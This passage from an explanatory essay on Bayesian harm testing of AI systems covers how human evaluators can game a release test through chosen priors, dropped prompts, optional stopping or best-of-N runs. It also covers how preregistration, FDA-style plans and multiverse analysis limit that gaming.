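| Harmful outputs in 1,000 | Smallest *b* that passes the system | Prior probability of a rate below 0.2% | Chance of this count or a lower one at a true rate of 0.2% |
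|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 496 | 63% | 13.5% |
| 1 | about 1,370 | 94% | 41% |
| 2 | about 2,150 | 98.6% | 68% |
| 3 | about 2,870 | 99.7% | 86% |

An analyst who is willing to use priors as far down the table as the last row will pass a system at the limit 86% of the time. Under the priors in the last two rows, the system would pass without any test, because more than 95% of the prior probability is already below the limit. A developer who had to register one of these priors before testing would have to defend it without knowing whether he needed it. If he writes the prior after seeing the result, he can choose one that is just optimistic enough to pass. After one harmful output, for example, he would need a prior with a mean of about 1 in 1,400, which looks unremarkable.

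A rigged prior is in one respect easier to catch than rigged data, because a report can print the prior in full, while readers cannot see outputs the analyst left out. But this helps only if the report prints the prior and somebody works out what it implies. Many of the published analyses in the audits described earlier did not fully specify their priors, and even experts may struggle to interpret a prior's formula in a model with many parameters.

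Readers also can't tell from a printed formula why the analyst chose it. Analysts often have good reasons to revise a prior while they build a model, for example when simulated data show that it predicts absurd counts, and they can do this before the test. Getting a final bound that is too high is not a good reason to revise the prior, but the published formula may look the same in both cases.

### Selecting the data under a fixed prior

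Fixing the prior doesn't prevent selection elsewhere in the analysis. *Posterior-Hacking* (Simonsohn, 2014) gives two examples in which the prior never changes and the Bayesian result is still misleading. The title adapts "p-hacking", the practice of trying different analyses or subsets of the data until the p-value falls below the threshold for statistical significance.

The first example reuses a deliberately absurd experiment in which Simonsohn and two colleagues reported that listening to the song "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students 1.4 years younger. They did this by checking the data as they came in, dropping one experimental condition and picking a convenient covariate, a variable used to adjust the comparison. When Simonsohn put the selected data into a standard Bayesian program, the resulting 95% interval supported the effect about as strongly as the conventional interval did.

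His second example simulates experiments in which the true effect is zero. An honest researcher who requires a p-value below 0.01 gets a false positive 1% of the time. If a researcher starts with 20 people per group and adds 10 more when the first result misses the threshold, the rate rises to 1.7%. With the same practice but a required Bayes factor above 3, the rate is 1.8%. Simonsohn then let the researcher also choose among three outcome measures, drop a condition and drop outliers. With all four kinds of freedom, the false-positive rate was 20.1% for the p-value and 20.8% for the Bayes factor. The close match depends on his default prior for the effect size, under which a Bayes factor of 3 nearly corresponds to a p-value of 0.01.

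The same tactics work in a harm test. With the Jeffreys prior and the 0.2% limit, a system whose true rate is exactly 0.2% has a 13.5% chance of passing a test of 1,000 outputs. If the evaluator may extend a failed test to 2,000 outputs, the system also passes with one harmful output in 2,000, and its overall chance of passing rises to 17.2%.

Dropping prompts is a more effective way to raise the chance of passing. Suppose the test covers 50 topics with 20 independent outputs each, and the evaluator may exclude one topic afterwards as unrepresentative. If the remaining 980 outputs are all harmless, they give a bound of 0.196%, so the system passes whenever all the harmful outputs fall within a single topic. This raises the chance of passing to 41%.

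Running the whole test several times and reporting one clean run is even more effective. The chance that at least one run is clean is 52% with five runs and 77% with ten. In each case, the analyst could truthfully say she had fixed the Jeffreys prior before the test. Simonsohn concludes that readers of a Bayesian analysis need the same disclosure as readers of any other, because they cannot evaluate the evidence without knowing how the researcher collected and selected it.

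### What a plan has to fix

A plan that names only the prior therefore leaves most of these routes open. The table lists each item an evaluator should record before a harm test, with an example of what can happen if she leaves that item unspecified. Where possible, the examples use figures for the running test of 1,000 outputs.

| Item | What to record | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Its formula, the evidence behind it and any discount on older data | A "weakly informative" prior could give a bound anywhere from 0.04% to 0.30% after a clean test |
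| Alternative priors | The full list for the sensitivity analysis, and who proposed each one | The report includes only priors under which the system passes |
| Decision rule | The quantity, the limit and the required probability | Under the uniform prior, the system fails on its upper bound of 0.30%, so the analyst quotes the mean of 0.10% |
| Prompts | How the evaluator draws them, grounds for exclusion, outputs per prompt and sampling settings | Excluding one topic of 50 raises the chance of a wrong pass from 13.5% to 41% |
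| Judge | Its version and instructions, the score that counts as harmful, and how people will check flagged outputs | In Wan and colleagues' comparison, one judge's harm rate was 4.6% or 1.3%, depending on the cut-off |
| Sample size | The number of outputs and of runs, including pilot runs | Reporting the best of ten runs raises the chance of a wrong pass to 77% |
| Stopping rule | When testing ends, and whether it may resume | One optional extension raises the chance of a wrong pass to 17.2% |
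| Deviations | Who may approve a change, and how the report will show it | The evaluator changes the analysis after a bad result and does not mention it |

Some priors need more detail than a name and two numbers. An evaluator who registers a spike-and-slab prior must specify the slab as well as the spike's weight, because the choice of slab can raise the number of clean outputs needed from 18 to nearly 18,000, as described earlier. For a hierarchical model, she must fix the prior on how much the prompts vary.

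Several entries in the plan depend on one another. A uniform prior, a limit of 0.2% and a sample of 1,000 outputs are each reasonable, but together they set a test that no system can pass. An evaluator should therefore work out in advance which counts of harmful outputs would let the system pass, and list them in the plan. For a single rate this takes a few lines of code, and the list also makes the decision rule hard to reinterpret later.

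The entry on deviations matters because some changes are unavoidable. A company may withdraw the language model chosen as judge, or the evaluator may find that a tenth of the prompts are duplicates. It is safest to decide on the change before looking at the labels, and to report the planned analysis, if it can still be run, alongside the new one.

### What the FDA asks of Bayesian trials

Companies that test their own drugs also benefit from a favourable prior. The FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian trials, released for public comment in January 2026, describes how a company should commit to a prior. The guidance was still a draft on 5 June, according to Clinical Leader's trade newsletter *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026).

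Under the draft, the company should also submit the prior early enough for the agency to respond before the trial begins. If the prior is informative, the company should set its criteria for including earlier studies before it looks for them, and describe how it avoided picking the most favourable ones. It should also consider evidence that casts doubt on the drug, and explain why it excluded any source.

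The FDA adds that it can help to decide how much to borrow from earlier trials before seeing their results. A developer could do the same with earlier models by choosing which releases are comparable to the new one, and what fraction of their outputs to count, before anyone looks up how many of those outputs were harmful.

Borrowing under a plan of this kind has already supported an approval. In 2022, the FDA approved Rebyota, which prevents repeated infection with the bacterium *C. difficile*. The main analysis of its final-stage trial incorporated data from an earlier placebo-controlled trial.

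The draft also asks for a numerical success criterion, usually that the posterior probability of a large enough benefit exceeds some level c. For a harm test, the equivalent is

Pr(θ < L | data) > c

where L is the limit on the harm rate. If the prior accurately summarises the existing evidence, a company can interpret the posterior probability directly, so that a 98% probability of benefit leaves a 2% chance that the drug does not work. If the prior is noninformative, the company can instead calibrate c, which means setting it so that an ineffective drug succeeds no more than a fixed share of the time, typically 2.5%.

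In a harm test on a single rate, calibrating the threshold c leads to the same verdict under every default prior. Under each of these priors, fewer harmful outputs mean a higher posterior probability that the rate is below the limit, so choosing c amounts to choosing the maximum number of harmful outputs a system can produce and still pass. Suppose a system at the 0.2% limit may pass at most 5% of the time. In a test of 1,000 outputs, no system can pass, because a system at the limit produces zero harmful outputs 13.5% of the time. In a test of 1,497 outputs, a system passes only if it produces none. These results are the same for the Jeffreys and uniform priors because calibration sets a different c for each.

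However, calibration also cancels the effect of an informative prior, even one supported by good evidence. The FDA therefore accepts that trials borrowing earlier data may need other criteria.

For those trials, the agency distinguishes the analysis prior, which the company uses to calculate the result, from design priors, which generate the true effects in simulated trials. The simulations show how often the plan would lead to a wrong conclusion if the analysis prior were mistaken. Suppose a developer registers the Jeffreys prior and a test of 1,000 outputs. With these choices, a system passes only if none of the outputs is harmful. The posterior then gives a system that passes a 4.5% chance of exceeding the 0.2% limit. If the harm rates of comparable systems follow a Beta(1, 999) distribution, only 1.8% of the systems that pass will exceed it. If they follow the more pessimistic Beta(1,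 99), 11% will. The draft recommends including pessimistic design priors and simulating cases in which the data conflict with the prior.

After the trial, the company should report whether it met the criterion and supply enough code and settings to reproduce the analysis. Submitting the plan early gives the agency a chance to object to a lenient prior while the company can still change it. An AI developer that posts its own plan on a public registry can prove when it did so, but perhaps nobody has checked whether the prior is reasonable.

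### Ways around a registered plan

Verifying that a prior was fixed before anyone saw the data is harder for a language model than for a drug. A drug trial's data do not exist until patients have enrolled and received treatment, but a developer can privately generate a thousand outputs and look at the results before registering the plan.

How much a developer gains from rehearsing a test before registering it depends on whether the registered test repeats the rehearsal. With greedy decoding on the same prompts, the system will give nearly the same answers both times, so the developer already knows the result. If an outside evaluator draws new prompts and samples new outputs, a rehearsal that went well by chance does not help. The developer can still learn from the rehearsal which kinds of prompt the system handles well, and restrict the plan to those. The test will then tend to find a low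 rate, which will be correct for those prompts but may be far below the rate in real use.

A developer can legitimately include a pilot run in the prior if it discloses the run and keeps the pilot outputs out of the test data. If 1,000 clean pilot outputs enter the prior and are counted again as test data, the Jeffreys bound falls from 0.19% to 0.10% without any new evidence.

A developer can also register ten plans and publish only one that gave a clean test, which is as misleading as reporting the best of ten unregistered runs. A public registry reveals this if it identifies the developer and the system and releases every plan after a fixed time. Keeping each plan in a private file with a trustworthy date does not reveal it, because the developer can leave the other nine files unpublished.

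If an evaluator's plan says only that she will use "a standard default prior", she can choose between the Jeffreys and uniform priors after the test and report that she followed her plan, without hiding anything. Peikert, Ernst and Brandmaier (2023) write in *Why does preregistration increase the persuasiveness of evidence?* that researchers escape the restrictions they set themselves in two ways, by making loose plans or by deviating from their plans later. They add that researchers may do either for sensible scientific reasons as well as to get the results they want.

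### How closely researchers follow their plans

Maziarz's *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* reviews evidence from fields where registration is more established. One study he cites found that about half of registered psychology experiments did not report all the hypotheses in their plans. Another compared 300 psychology papers with their plans and found that the plans often lacked methodological detail and that the papers often deviated from them without disclosing it. A third examined 27 early registered papers and found that only one reported all its deviations.

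Some gaps in plans are unintentional. Researchers who observed a registered clinical trial in the Netherlands found that the team made some decisions without noticing that there were alternatives, so it could not have registered those choices in advance. Similarly, an evaluator who always uses the same judge might never think to record its version.

Early registries also required little information. According to Maziarz, ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American registry, at first required details such as the treatment and who could take part, but not the main outcome or the analysis. A company could therefore register a trial and still choose almost freely what to report.

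Detailed plans seem to work better. Maziarz cites a study of nearly 16,000 test statistics from economics experiments, which concluded that a sufficiently detailed analysis plan can meaningfully reduce p-hacking. He also considers Registered Reports more effective at getting null results published. For these, a journal reviews the plan and provisionally accepts the paper before the researchers run the study, so publication doesn't depend on a particular result. In a comparable arrangement for a harm test, an outside body would review the plan and publish the result whatever it was.

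Maziarz judges the overall evidence to be mixed. Registration reduces selective publication and makes p-hacking harder, but estimates of the size of these effects vary with how they are measured and how strict the plans are. He quotes one defender of registration who argues that it is too early for a proper test, because so many plans are vague and so many researchers depart from them. These studies cover psychology, economics and medicine, so they only roughly indicate how AI evaluators would behave.

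### Whether the date of a prior matters

One can argue that it should not matter when a prior was written down, because Bayes' theorem does not depend on the date. A Beta(1, 1370) prior and one harmful output in 1,000 give the same posterior whether the analyst wrote down the prior a year before the test or an hour after it. If the evidence for the prior is good, it is equally good at either time.

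Hitzig and Stegenga (2020), in *The Problem of New Evidence*, examine the same puzzle for hypotheses and conclude that timing matters in some cases but not others. In one of their examples, a coin lands heads 503 times in 1,000 tosses. The result is equally good evidence that the coin is fair whether someone proposed that hypothesis before or after the tosses. In another, Mary wins the lottery and Joe then says it was rigged in her favour, which sounds like resentment. If Joe had said so before the draw, her win would be much stronger evidence that he was right.

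They explain the difference by what a successful prediction suggests about the person who made it. Joe's prediction would suggest that he knew something about how the lottery worked. Everyone already understands how fair coins behave, so a successful prediction about the coin reveals nothing more about what the predictor knows.

Their argument concerns hypotheses and analyses, but it suggests a test for priors too. If a developer builds a prior from published counts on an earlier model, using a discount that an outside standard prescribes, anyone can check the calculation, so knowing when the prior was recorded adds little, as with the coin. If the prior instead rests on the developer's judgement that the new model is much safer than the old one, readers cannot check that judgement directly. Recording the prior before the test at least shows that the developer did not derive it from the result,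 and a good prediction is some evidence that the judgement is sound.

Hitzig and Stegenga also set out the cost of searching in Bayesian terms. The probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E is

Pr(H | E) = Pr(H) · Pr(E | H) / Pr(E)

A researcher who tries many analyses is likely to find at least one that looks favourable, whether or not the hypothesis H is true. That raises Pr(E), the probability of getting such evidence, and so weakens the support it gives to H. But searching can also raise Pr(E | H), because a researcher who looks in more places is more likely to find a real effect. If H is true, a plan fixed in advance is therefore worthwhile when it lowers Pr(E) by a larger proportion than it lowers Pr(E | H).

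They therefore offer a modest defence of registration, including flexible plans that researchers do not follow exactly. Their example is an evaluation of a governance programme in Sierra Leone. The economists who ran the evaluation listed three hypotheses before the programme began, added eight after it ended but before they analysed the data, and added a twelfth while writing the paper. They told readers when they had added each one. The plan let readers compare the original list with the final one and judge how far the researchers had searched.

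An evaluator could label priors the same way, marking which she registered and which she added after the test. However, Hitzig and Stegenga acknowledge that dishonest researchers might use a flexible plan to appear open, and they leave that problem to other work. This gap is serious for harm tests when a developer's release date depends on the result.

Peikert and colleagues make a broader case for registration. They define theoretical risk as the probability that a study would fail to support a hypothesis if the hypothesis were false. A successful prediction is persuasive when this risk was high, so researchers have an incentive to make the risk look higher than it was, and readers usually cannot tell how high it really was. They argue that registration mainly serves to reduce this uncertainty. It can do so without increasing the risk, so it can be useful even for exploratory work.

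Suppose a reader thinks a system's harm rate is equally likely to be 0.01% or 0.2%, and learns only that the system passed the release test. If she knows that the developer had committed to the Jeffreys prior and 1,000 outputs, a system with the lower rate had a 90% chance of passing and one with the higher rate had a 13.5% chance, so the probability of the lower rate rises to 87%. If she knows that the developer would have chosen a prior that let the system pass with up to three harmful outputs, those chances are almost 100% and 86%, and the probability of the lower rate rises to only 54%. If she considers both kinds of developer equally likely, she arrives at 66%, so an honest developer who does not register loses much of the credit his test deserves.

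Publishing the counts would help a reader who wants to redo the calculation more than registering the prior would. She would still need assurance that only one test was run and that nobody chose the prompts or the judge after seeing the labels. Registering the prior matters most to people who act on the verdict without redoing the calculation, such as a release committee with a fixed limit.

Maziarz doubts that even a plan that fixes every decision unambiguously would solve the problem across a whole field, because results often depend on small, defensible choices of design and analysis, and researchers have incentives to make choices that produce publishable findings. Experienced researchers can often guess which choices will help them, so they can select a favourable design and then register it, which he calls "pre-hacking". For example, a drug company might register a trial that enrols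 only the patients most likely to benefit.

His main argument is about academic researchers who compete to publish something new, so that one team's registered result contradicts another's. Harm testing has different incentives, but they could lead to a similar conflict. A developer could register ordinary user requests, a strict definition of harm and a prior based on its previous model. A critic could register adversarial requests, a broad definition and a prior based on the worst comparable system. Both could follow their plans exactly, without fitting anything to the result, and still publish very different harm rates for the same system.

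Maziarz mentions multiverse analysis as one alternative, in which researchers run many defensible versions of an analysis and report all the results. For a harm test, the developer and the critic could agree on one set of prompts and one judge, each register a prior, and apply both priors to the same outputs. Any difference between their estimates would come from the priors, and each side would have to defend its prior with evidence it had cited before the test.
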